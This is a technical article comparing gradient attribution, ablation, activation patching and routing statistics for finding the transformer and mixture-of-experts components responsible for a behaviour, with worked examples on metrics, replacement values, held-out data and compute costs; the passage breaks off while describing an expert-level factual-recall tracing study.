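# Finding the model components responsible for a behaviour: gradient attribution, counterfactual ablation and routing statistics compared

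## What is being selected, and the three kinds of score

In neural network research, localisation is the search for the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. A language model that completes "Paris is in" with "France" runs those words through thousands of internal parts, and perhaps only a few of them supply the country. Researchers give every part a score and keep the highest-scoring ones. There are three main kinds of score: statistics on how much a part contributes during ordinary use, measurements of what changes when researchers remove or replace it, and gradients, which estimate how the result would respond to a small change in it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, divides the methods in roughly the same way, into magnitude analysis, causal attribution and gradient detection.

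### Components of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this vector as a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the total. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into one score, or logit, for every possible next token.

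The updates come from two kinds of block. An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which adds information from earlier tokens to the current one. A feed-forward block works on one token at a time and consists of neurons, each with an input pattern and an output vector. A neuron's activation is a single number that depends on how well the current vector matches the input pattern. The block multiplies each neuron's output vector by that neuron's activation and adds up the results.

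A component is any part of the network that a researcher can score and change separately, such as a layer, an attention head or a neuron. Apart from a normalisation step, the logits are a sum of direct contributions from every head, every feed-forward block and the original token vector, so it makes sense to talk about one component's share of the result. A component also affects the logits indirectly, because later layers take the running total as their input and will compute something different if an earlier component changes.

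In early studies, removing a significant fraction of a model's attention heads did little harm to its performance. Ferrando and colleagues trace the idea that a few components matter more than the rest to these studies. Researchers then began to ask which parts support which abilities, and what they need to find depends on their purpose. Understanding how a model recalls a capital city requires the components that take part and the order in which they act. Correcting an outdated fact requires a small set of weights to change, so that everything else stays as it was. Removing an ability or a memorised private document requires all the components that hold it, since one that the search misses may be enough to bring it back.

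Pruning uses the bottom of the ranking to find components that the model can do without. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, kept the top-scoring 75 per cent of neurons in six models and preserved on average 91 to 98 per cent of the original performance. Keeping only half of the neurons cut the models' memory use by 36 to 43 per cent. Pruning needs the bottom of the ranking to be right, and a score that is good at finding the most important component may not be good at finding the least important one.

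### The mixture-of-experts layer

In a dense transformer every token passes through the whole feed-forward block of every layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many smaller feed-forward networks side by side instead, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets the model hold far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it has to use on any one token. The layer works as follows:

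1. The router, a small network, takes the token's vector x and computes a score for each expert.
2. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
3. A function of the scores gives each selected expert i a positive gate weight, gᵢ(x).
4. Each selected expert computes its own output, Eᵢ(x), and the layer adds these outputs together in proportion to their gate weights.

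In one line:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts,

where y is the update that the layer adds to the running total.

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, the router might give a token scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1. The softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one, gives 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The layer keeps the first two experts and computes 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.23 E₂(x). Other models apply the softmax only to the selected scores, which would give the same two experts 0.73 and 0.27. Gate weights from different models are therefore not always on the same scale.

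Many MoE models also have one or more shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing and whose output the layer adds to the sum above. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a shared expert can hold the common knowledge that all tokens need, so the routed experts do not each have to store a copy. Qwen3-235B-A22B, by contrast, has 128 experts in each layer, uses 8 for each token and has no shared expert. Counting how often a shared expert is used is uninformative, because it processes every token whatever the text is about.

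According to DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3 per cent, are active for each token. It has 61 layers, each with 1 shared expert and 384 routed experts, and 6 of the routed experts process any given token. That makes 23,424 routed experts to choose among, containing about 72 million neurons. In the first three layers, a fixed, unlearned function of the token's identity picks the experts, so counts of their use there reflect little more than which tokens the text contains.

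Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that the expert is a good unit to select. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a handful of neurons at a time. Classifiers that used a single neuron from an expert often did nearly as well as those that used many, while single-neuron classifiers on dense models did poorly. Whole experts also had functions that could be described, often narrow ones such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Zhou and colleagues looked inside the experts and found a less clear division of function. They selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for a domain such as medicine or code. The sets selected from two samples of text overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent when the samples came from the same domain, against 15 to 24 per cent for different domains, but the neurons for one domain were in experts that also served others.

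Herbst and colleagues also reject the idea that an expert stands for a broad domain, so these results conflict less than they might seem to. A researcher who selects a whole expert because of its role in medicine will probably also select some neurons unrelated to medicine.

### Three scores

**Routing statistics** measure how much a component takes part in the computation. The simplest is routing frequency, the share of tokens in a dataset for which the router selects a given expert. Gate mass also reflects how strongly the expert is weighted. It is the expert's gate weight averaged over all tokens, counted as zero where the router doesn't select the expert. An expert selected for one token in ten, always with a gate weight of 0.3, has a routing frequency of 0.1 and a gate mass of 0.03. Heads and neurons in a dense model have no router, but the size of their activations plays a similar role.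 Computing any of these statistics only requires running the model on some text and keeping a tally. But a selected expert's output may still be close to zero, as Herbst and colleagues point out. They therefore multiply the gate weight by the length of the expert's output vector, which gives the size of the update the expert adds.

**Ablation** measures how the model's behaviour changes without the component. The researcher chooses a number to represent the behaviour, then records it in a normal run and again with the component's output set to zero or some uninformative value. The score is the difference between the two runs. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) use the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Their score for an expert at one token is the loss without the expert minus the loss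 with it, so a positive score means that the expert improved the prediction. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that switching off one expert in one layer cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. If "brain" were the correct word, the loss would have risen by about 1.4, the natural logarithm of four.

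Activation patching, which is closely related to ablation, replaces a component's output with its output from another run of the model. For example, one can take the output of a feed-forward block while the model processes "Paris is in" and insert it while the model processes "Rome is in". If the answer switches from Italy to France, that block's output was enough to change the country. Both techniques need at least one run per component, which takes a lot of compute for a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 23,424 routed experts.

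**Gradients** estimate how the metric would respond to a small change in the component. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slope of the metric with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying the slope by the change that one has in mind gives an estimate of the effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) sets this out for neurons:

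score = (activation on the original input − activation on the alternative input) × slope of the metric.

If a neuron's activation is 0.8 on one input and 0.3 on the other, and the slope is 2, the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the metric is sensitive to that activation. This method is called attribution patching, and it approximates activation patching with less compute. Ferrando and colleagues note that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the network. The approximation assumes that the slope is constant between the two activations.

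### Observing and intervening

Routing statistics are collected from a model running undisturbed, while ablation measures what happens when part of the model is changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl places association and intervention on separate levels of a hierarchy of causal claims, and evidence of association does not by itself settle a claim about intervention. For example, the number of fire engines at a fire correlates with the damage because large fires attract more engines and do more damage, but sending fewer engines would not reduce the damage.

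In an MoE layer, how often the router selects an expert may not match how much that expert affects the behaviour, for several ordinary reasons that selection counts don't reveal. The router may constantly select an expert that adds almost nothing. Several experts may add nearly the same vector, so the others compensate for the loss of any one. A later layer may cancel an expert's contribution. An expert that the router rarely selects may also be decisive for the few tokens it processes.

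Engmann and colleagues recall two earlier cases in which researchers read too much into observation. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention weights, which many had taken as explanations of a model's predictions, did not predict the effect of altering the corresponding inputs. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an input mattered, looked much the same after the model's weights were randomised. Routing statistics look like a third case, since Engmann and colleagues tested four of them in three MoE models and none reliably predicted the effect of removing an expert.

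A gradient gives the exact effect of a tiny change to a component's output without anyone making that change, but it only estimates the effect of removing the component completely. Ablation actually intervenes on the model, but its result holds only for the replacement the researcher used. Ferrando and colleagues warn that setting an output to zero can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

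### Why the rankings differ

The three scores can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose that an artificial network has four components with outputs a = 2, b = 2, c = 1.5 and d = 0.2, and that the behaviour metric is

M = min(a + b, 1) + min(c, 1) + 2d.

| Component | Size of output | Fall in M if the output becomes zero | Slope of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 0 |
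| c | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

Ranking by output size puts a and b first, ablation puts c first, and the gradient puts d first. Components a and b duplicate each other, so removing either one alone does not change M, while removing both lowers it by 1. Component c is saturated, so small changes in its output do not affect M. Component d has a small output, but M changes steeply with it.

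The best ranking may depend on what the researcher does next. Component d is the obvious choice for strengthening the behaviour with a small adjustment, while c is better for weakening it by switching off one component. To save memory, the researcher could delete a or b, but not both.

Real models show disagreements of the same kind. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight ways of scoring neurons before sorting them into groups. The first 10,000 groups reached a coverage of 9.94 per cent with a score that multiplied activation by gradient, and between 2.53 and 2.74 per cent with three scores based on activation alone. These figures measure how well the scores serve one method of grouping, so they do not establish that the neurons the better score ranks highest cause anything.

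The choice of score can also change a scientific conclusion. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined 17 language models from five families. In one test they looked for neurons that respond to the size of numbers. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number found only neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number grows, whereas a criterion that allowed other shapes found neurons in every model that peak at a middle value. In another test they ranked neurons by their importance for particular languages, ablated the top fraction and measured how much worse the model became at each language. They did this once with neurons ranked by gradient times activation and once with neurons ranked by the difference in activation between languages. Both rankings were reasonable, but the asymmetry between the languages reversed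 direction from one to the other.

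## Decisions to make before scoring anything

Before computing any score, a researcher must choose a number to represent the behaviour, the kind of component to rank, the token positions to include, how many components to select and which data to keep for testing. These choices affect the ranking whichever score the researcher uses, and they depend on the purpose of the selection and the available compute.

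### Metrics for short answers

Much of the research on behaviour metrics uses a small task, indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The metric could be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the probability of "Mary", or whether "Mary" is the model's top prediction.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most. A component that makes every name more likely raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels out. Because logits are roughly sums of contributions, a component that adds 1 to the difference does so more or less regardless of the others. Probabilities don't add up this way, and adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is coarser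 still, because it changes only when the correct answer overtakes its rivals, so all the credit can go to whichever component happens to push it past them.

The logit difference can also be misleading. If the model starts out strongly favouring "John", any damage that makes its output more random will raise the difference, even if the damaged component has nothing to do with "Mary". You can see this by looking at the two logits separately.

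Zhang and Nanda (2023) show in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that measuring effects by probability can miss important components. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda altered the prompts so that the other name became correct, which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03. They then restored each head's original output in turn. Restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03, since probabilities can't be negative. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect, which for harmful heads meant below −0.027. One harmful head scored −0.022, so they missed it, but they detected both when they used the logit difference. Probability is therefore a poor choice for finding components that suppress a behaviour.

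Some questions have many correct answers. In *greater-than* tasks, a model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with any number above 41. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the total probability of the numbers above 41 minus the total probability of the others.

Another metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after an intervention. It registers every change, including irrelevant ones. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard functions in the PyTorch software library lose accuracy when two distributions are nearly the same, and that these errors affected 19 to 59 per cent of the scores for connections in GPT-2 models. Removing an unimportant component hardly changes the output, so the errors should matter most at the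 bottom of the ranking, which pruning relies on.

### Metrics for longer answers

When an answer has several tokens, one shortcut is to score only the first, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for the names of countries. This works if the first token identifies the answer, but "United" doesn't distinguish the United States from the United Kingdom.

When the output is whole sentences, a common metric is the loss on a reference answer the researcher has written or collected. Suppose we want to find the experts that help a model summarise articles. Every reference answer begins with the same five tokens, "Here is a summary:", followed by 45 tokens of summary. Expert A makes the model open with that phrase, and expert B helps it pick out the main points.

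Without A, the probability of "Here" as the first word falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so the loss on that token rises by ln 8, or about 2.1. In practice the model would skip the opening phrase and write an equally good summary. Without B, the opening phrase is just as likely, but the summary gets worse, and the loss on each of the summary's 45 tokens rises by 0.04, or 1.8 in total.

If the researcher measures the loss only on the opening phrase, A scores 2.1 and B scores 0. On the whole answer, A still ranks first, by 2.1 to 1.8. Excluding the opening phrase gives 0 for A and 1.8 for B, which is the right order for this purpose. The researcher can instead cancel out the opening by subtracting the loss on a second answer that has the same opening but summarises a different article.

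Real models show a similar dependence on wording. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B and estimated which internal features contributed to each answer. Answers with similar meanings could have quite different contributing features, so references in several wordings are safer than a single one. However, a study of reasoning length might need to keep the opening words, because according to *Beyond the Opening* (2026), first words such as "First" and "Okay" have a lasting influence on how long a model reasons.

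The mistake in a long answer can sometimes be located. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses several language models to suggest the first token that makes the answer go wrong, then pairs that token with an alternative. This gives a logit difference at a single position.

Judging the text the model writes comes closest to measuring the behaviour, but it is slow and provides no gradient, because the model picks each word in a discrete step. A practical compromise is to use a faster metric after checking that it tracks the behaviour. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) did this for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. The metric was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option matching the irrelevant number. When the irrelevant number was high, the metric's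 correlation with the shift in the model's estimates was 0.73 and 0.75 in two base models, but only 0.18 in an instruction-tuned version of Llama. Components selected with this metric in that model may have little to do with anchoring.

Answer words can cause the same problem as an opening phrase. Owusu and colleagues rotated the answer options among the letters so that a component favouring one letter would not stand out. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) reversed its yes/no questions for a similar reason.

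### Components, connections and positions

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units and moving to finer ones. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They disrupted the model's recall of facts by adding noise to the subject of each sentence, then restored the original output of one MoE layer at a time. Restoring layer 44 recovered the most recall. Within that layer, one expert accounted for 51.4 per cent of the average effect.

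The same procedure gave a different result in Mixtral-8x7B, which has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token. The expert the researchers selected restored less than the other active experts on average, but the pair the router selected restored more than other pairs. Ranking single experts would therefore be misleading here.

Researchers can also rank connections, each of which carries the output of one component to one later component. Owusu and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked components or connections and measured how much of the anchoring signal remained, averaged over a range of sizes for the kept set. For high numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, attribution patching scored 0.92 out of 1 with connections and 0.49 with components.

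The test must then use the same unit as the search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a selected component, instead of only the selected ones, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Connections have no weights of their own, so someone who plans to delete or retrain part of a model will usually need to select components.

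The choice of token positions also affects the scores. Lu and colleagues intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so their scores omit any effect an expert had while the model was processing the subject. An influential hypothesis holds that much of factual recall happens at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda found that the evidence for this depends partly on the metric. In GPT-2 XL, the effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they used the logit difference.

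With routing statistics, the choice of positions determines which tokens to count. If the router selects an expert only at the one decisive token in each 50-token prompt, the expert's routing frequency over the whole prompt is 0.02, and an expert that handles punctuation could easily rank above it.

### How many to select

Choosing a fixed number of components is simple but arbitrary. Li and colleagues instead used a stopping rule to find the attention heads that make the answer of Pythia-410M, a small model with 384 heads, depend on how often two symbols occur in the prompt. They added heads until ablating the set removed at least 85 per cent of the effect and patching it reproduced at least 70 per cent, up to a limit of 12 heads. One head was enough when the symbols were in one order, but 12 were not enough in another order.

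Li and colleagues tested each new head together with those already in the set, because the combined effect of several heads isn't simply the sum of their individual effects. Even this search would miss duplicates such as components a and b in the earlier four-component example.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, evaluates each method at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections, rather than at one cut-off, and combines the results. A method therefore gets credit for recovering most of the behaviour with very few connections.

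Another choice is whether to rank all components together or give each layer a quota, meaning a fixed number of components to select. Zhang and Nanda note that GPT-2's first feed-forward block has a large influence on the output whatever the task, so a single ranking may select it every time. A quota limits this problem, as does subtracting scores on normal data. But a quota of five experts per layer in a 48-layer model selects 240 experts, many of them probably from layers with little role in the behaviour. Quotas are therefore better suited to pruning, where every layer has to keep working, than to studying a behaviour that a few layers produce.

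### Discovery data and held-out data

A ranking of thousands of components will contain some that score highly by luck. If none of 6,144 experts had any effect and their measured scores were normally distributed noise, about eight would still score more than three standard deviations above the average. Their scores would drop toward the average on fresh data. Researchers therefore select components on discovery data and measure the effect of the selected set on held-out data.

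Lu and colleagues split 256 facts into a discovery half and a held-out half. They considered only experts that were active in at least 64 of the 128 discovery prompts, so that one or two unusual prompts could not decide the result. In Mixtral, layer 19 had the largest effect on the discovery half, but layer 21 had a slightly larger effect than layer 19 on the held-out half (0.496 against 0.457). Without the split, layer 19 might have seemed to stand out more than it did.

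If the researcher also uses the held-out data to choose the number of components or other details, they need a third set for the final test. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) uses 192 prompts for discovery, 200 prompt pairs for validation and 500 prompts for evaluation.

The held-out prompts should also differ meaningfully from the discovery prompts. For the indirect-object task, the private test set of Mueller and colleagues has names and objects that don't occur in the public data. In three of the four symbol orders that Li and colleagues tested, the same prompts recur in the selection and evaluation batches, so this split provides little evidence about new prompts. Their test on ordinary language is more convincing. Ablating eight heads selected on symbolic prompts lowered accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for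 random sets of heads from the same layers.

Li and colleagues also derive how much discovery data a reliable shortlist of heads needs. With n independent pairs of prompts and N candidates, all the average scores lie within

η = ν √(2 ln(2N/δ) / n)

of their true values, except with probability δ. Here ν describes how much a component's score varies from pair to pair, and for a normal distribution it is the standard deviation. Applied to 6,144 experts, 500 pairs and δ = 0.05, the formula gives η = 0.22ν. The top 20 are certain to be the right 20, with the same 95 per cent confidence, if the true gap between the 20th and 21st scores exceeds twice that, about 0.45ν. Four times as much data would halve the gap, while doubling the number of candidates makes little difference. The formula assumes that extreme scores are rare, so an expert that is decisive for a handful of prompts may need far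 more data.

If a second sample gives a different selection, the first may still be valid. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeatedly searched five small models for the connections behind a copying task. The selections differed from run to run but did the same job. They suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

### The purpose of the selection

Mueller and colleagues distinguish between finding the components that improve performance on a task and finding all those that affect it, for better or worse. Someone who wants to understand a behaviour needs the second kind of search, since the components that suppress the behaviour are part of the explanation. The first kind is right for removing a behaviour, because deleting a component that suppresses it would strengthen the behaviour.

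Steering, which changes activations while the model runs, needs sensitive components like d in the earlier example. Retraining changes the weights of the selected components, so those weights must be able to learn the new behaviour. Scores on the original model may not predict well whether they can.

### The cost of each method

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-30B-A3B 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 in all, with 8 active per token in each layer. With 500 prompts, the methods need the following numbers of passes:

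| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one expert at a time | 6,144 × 500 = 3,072,000 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 × 500 = 1,000 | 500 |
| Routing statistics | 500 | 0 |

Ablation also needs 500 runs without any component ablated, for comparison. Attribution patching needs two forward passes per prompt because, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains, every prompt must have an altered partner. It also needs one backward pass per prompt, which takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. At ten forward passes per second, ablation would take about three and a half days, attribution patching just over three minutes and routing statistics 50 seconds.

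Removing an expert that is inactive on a prompt changes nothing, so ablation can skip it. If only the last token matters, 8 experts are active in each of 48 layers, so ablation needs 384 passes per prompt and 192,000 in total, which takes a little over five hours. The saving shrinks when every position matters, because a 100-token prompt involves 800 selections in each layer and may leave few of the 128 experts unused.

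Choosing a layer first, as Lu and colleagues did, takes even fewer passes. Testing 48 layers on 500 prompts takes 24,000 passes, and testing the 8 active experts in the best layer adds 4,000. But this search can't find important experts in other layers. All these counts assume that one pass is enough to compute the metric. If the metric instead requires grading written answers of 200 tokens, the full set of ablations would produce more than 600 million tokens of text.

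The methods can also be used in sequence. Li and colleagues ranked the 384 heads by a quick estimate and kept 192, tested those individually to narrow them to 48, and searched for the best set only among the 48. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a shortlist of 100 experts would reduce the number of ablations from 3 million to 50,000. However, the quick estimate may exclude an important component before it is tested. For instance, a gradient-based shortlist would leave out component c from the earlier example.

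## Ablation and patching: measuring what a component does

For a behaviour metric M and a component c, the ablation score is

Δ(c) = M without c − M with c,

averaged over many prompts. Suppose that M is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and that it falls from 4 to 1 when a researcher disables a certain attention head. The head scores −3, which means that it supported the answer "Mary". A head that works against "Mary" would score above zero. With a loss as the metric, the signs are the other way round.

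The formula doesn't define "without c". Later layers always receive some value in place of the component's output, even if that value is zero, and the score depends on which value the researcher chooses.

### What to put in the component's place

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, and resampled ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen prompt.

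Suppose a component outputs a single number, 9 for sentences with a singular subject and 11 for sentences with a plural one, and the two kinds of sentence are equally common. Suppose also that the loss is the squared difference between the number the later layers receive and the number they would normally receive.

| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Zero | (9² + 11²) / 2 = 101 |
| Resampled (the right number half the time, off by 2 otherwise) | (0 + 2²) / 2 = 2 |
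| Mean (10) | 1 |

All three replacements remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Zero ablation also removes the value of about 10 that was present on every prompt. A researcher who relied on zero ablation would think the component was a hundred times more important than mean ablation suggests.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component's output carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value. A resampled value can make the later layers process a singular sentence as a plural one, and a zero can combine with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training, so that the later layers compute nonsense. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms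 dissociated in language models?* that when performance drops after zero ablation, one can't tell whether the component was important or the model was in a state it had never been in.

Mean ablation is usually less disruptive, but it can also produce impossible values. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, which they never reach. Resampling inserts a value that the component does produce, but the scores are noisy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them.

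Li and Janson propose a fourth method, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when c's output is a.

The loss here measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from those of the full model. The search for a* uses gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Resampling, for instance, picks a constant at random each time, and its average loss can't be lower than the loss with the best constant. Any extra damage from another such method must therefore be spoofing. In the example above, the best constant equals the mean, 10, because the loss is a squared difference. In a real model the two usually differ.

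Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. They also ran counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with the one it produces on the same sentence with different names.

| Method | Optimal-ablation score as a share of this method's score (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
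|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation score came from spoofing. Inflating every component's score equally would leave the ranking unchanged, but the correlation of 0.590 suggests that the inflation varied. The reference measure in the last column is also imperfect, because the two sentences share most of their words and the replacement can still carry information about the original prompt.

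Zero ablation is still sometimes the right choice. Mueller accepts it for units that are normally off, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a long list of values, most of them zero). It also has the same effect as deleting a component. Someone about to prune a head needs to know how the model performs without it, unless they plan to replace the head's output with the optimal constant.

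### Patching in two directions

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second prompt that the researcher has chosen for the purpose. The clean prompt calls up the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is as similar as possible but doesn't. There are two ways to combine them:

- **Noising** runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts c's output from the corrupted run. The score is M(clean run with corrupted c) − M(clean run). If the metric falls, the component's normal output was necessary for the behaviour.
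- **Denoising** runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts c's output from the clean run. The score is M(corrupted run with clean c) − M(corrupted run). If the metric rises, that output was sufficient to restore the behaviour, at least in part.

Dividing each score by the gap in M between the two unpatched runs makes the scores easier to read. If M is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and restoring a head raises it to 1, that head recovers 3 of the 6 points, or half.

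Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose that a behaviour needs both A and B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, so noising finds neither, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back, so denoising finds both. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference to classify connections between components as AND if only noising finds them, OR if only denoising does, and additive if both do.

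Denoising can show that a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour while missing earlier components that the behaviour depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the prompt is corrupted by replacing it with random words, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because that output already reflects what the head copied. Restoring only the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, which is the last step in producing "Prize", while noising finds both components.

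Patching reveals only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching with "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while patching with an Italian version identifies those that represent the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" identifies those that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves. A component that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, however much the behaviour depends on it. This selectivity is the main advantage over ablation, but it requires a suitable pair of prompts, and for behaviours such as writing a good summary it's not obvious what the corrupted prompt should be. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses noising by default and zero ablation only when no such pair is available.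 Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent of patching for individual weights.

A component can also affect another component without changing the output. Mueller illustrates this with a story from the philosophy of causation, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, a previous search had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but no features leading into it. Mueller repeated the search using that feature's activation as the metric, instead of the difference between two output logits, and found a chain of earlier features, from detectors of single numbers to detectors of increasing sequences. The effect on the output may be all that matters for pruning, but a second round of patching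 with an internal metric can fill in the earlier steps when the goal is to explain how the model arrives at its answer.

### Removing one expert from a mixture

Zero is an ordinary value for a routed expert, unlike for an attention head. In a layer with 128 experts and 8 active, 120 of them contribute exactly zero to any given token. But zeroing an active expert leaves the layer adding up seven experts instead of eight, with some of the gate weight missing, which never happens in normal use. The researcher has to decide how to handle the missing expert and its gate weight.

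Take the four-expert layer from the first section, with router scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and a softmax over the two selected scores. Its output is 0.73 E₁ + 0.27 E₂. Suppose that one full unit of E₁ adds 1 to the metric, one of E₂ adds 2 and one of E₃ adds 3, so that the layer adds 1.27. There are three ways to remove the second expert:

1. Keep the other gate weight as it was. The output is 0.73 E₁, and the metric falls by 0.54.
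2. Renormalise, which means scaling up the remaining gate weights so that they again add up to one. The output is E₁, and the metric falls by 0.27.
3. Bar the expert from selection, so that the router takes the next one on its list. The output is 0.87 E₁ + 0.13 E₃, and the metric falls by 0.01.

The second expert therefore looks important in the first case and dispensable in the third. Both are true, because the expert supplied much of the result and the model has a substitute for it.

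Later layers add another choice. Without the expert, the running total is different, and the routers further on may select different experts. Under natural rerouting, the researcher lets them. Under fixed routing, the researcher records the selections from the normal run and imposes them on the ablated one. Each combination answers a different question:

| In the expert's own layer | Later layers: fixed routing | Later layers: natural rerouting |
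|---|---|---|
| Keep the other gate weights | How much did this expert's update contribute, with every other expert in its usual place? | What does the loss of this update set off in the rest of the model? |
| Renormalise | Was it the content of the update that mattered, or only its size? | How would the model perform if it skipped this expert and used one fewer? |
| Bar the expert and let the router replace it | How good is the substitute at this layer's job? | How would the model perform if the expert no longer existed? |

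The top left cell is suited to explaining the original run, and the bottom right cell to pruning. The difference between the two columns is the part of the effect caused by later routers changing their selections. If a study says only that it "removed" an expert, readers can't tell which of the six questions it answered.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports the effects of barring experts in a small model with 1,024 experts per layer. Barring one expert associated with words about time cut the probability of such words by 33.7 per cent on relevant prompts, and barring a geographical expert cut the probability of geographical words by 23.2 per cent. The router was free to choose substitutes, but they evidently didn't make up the loss. Barring up to 99 of the time expert's neighbours as well made almost no further difference. Barring a random expert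 had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because a random expert is seldom among the few that the router selects.

### Tracing factual recall to a layer and then to an expert

Lu and colleagues used denoising to test whether a single expert accounts for an MoE layer's role in recalling a fact. They took the facts from CounterFact, a public dataset that gives each sentence a true ending and a false one. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true ending is "Virginia" and the false one is "Milan". They measured the logit of the true ending minus the logit of the false one.

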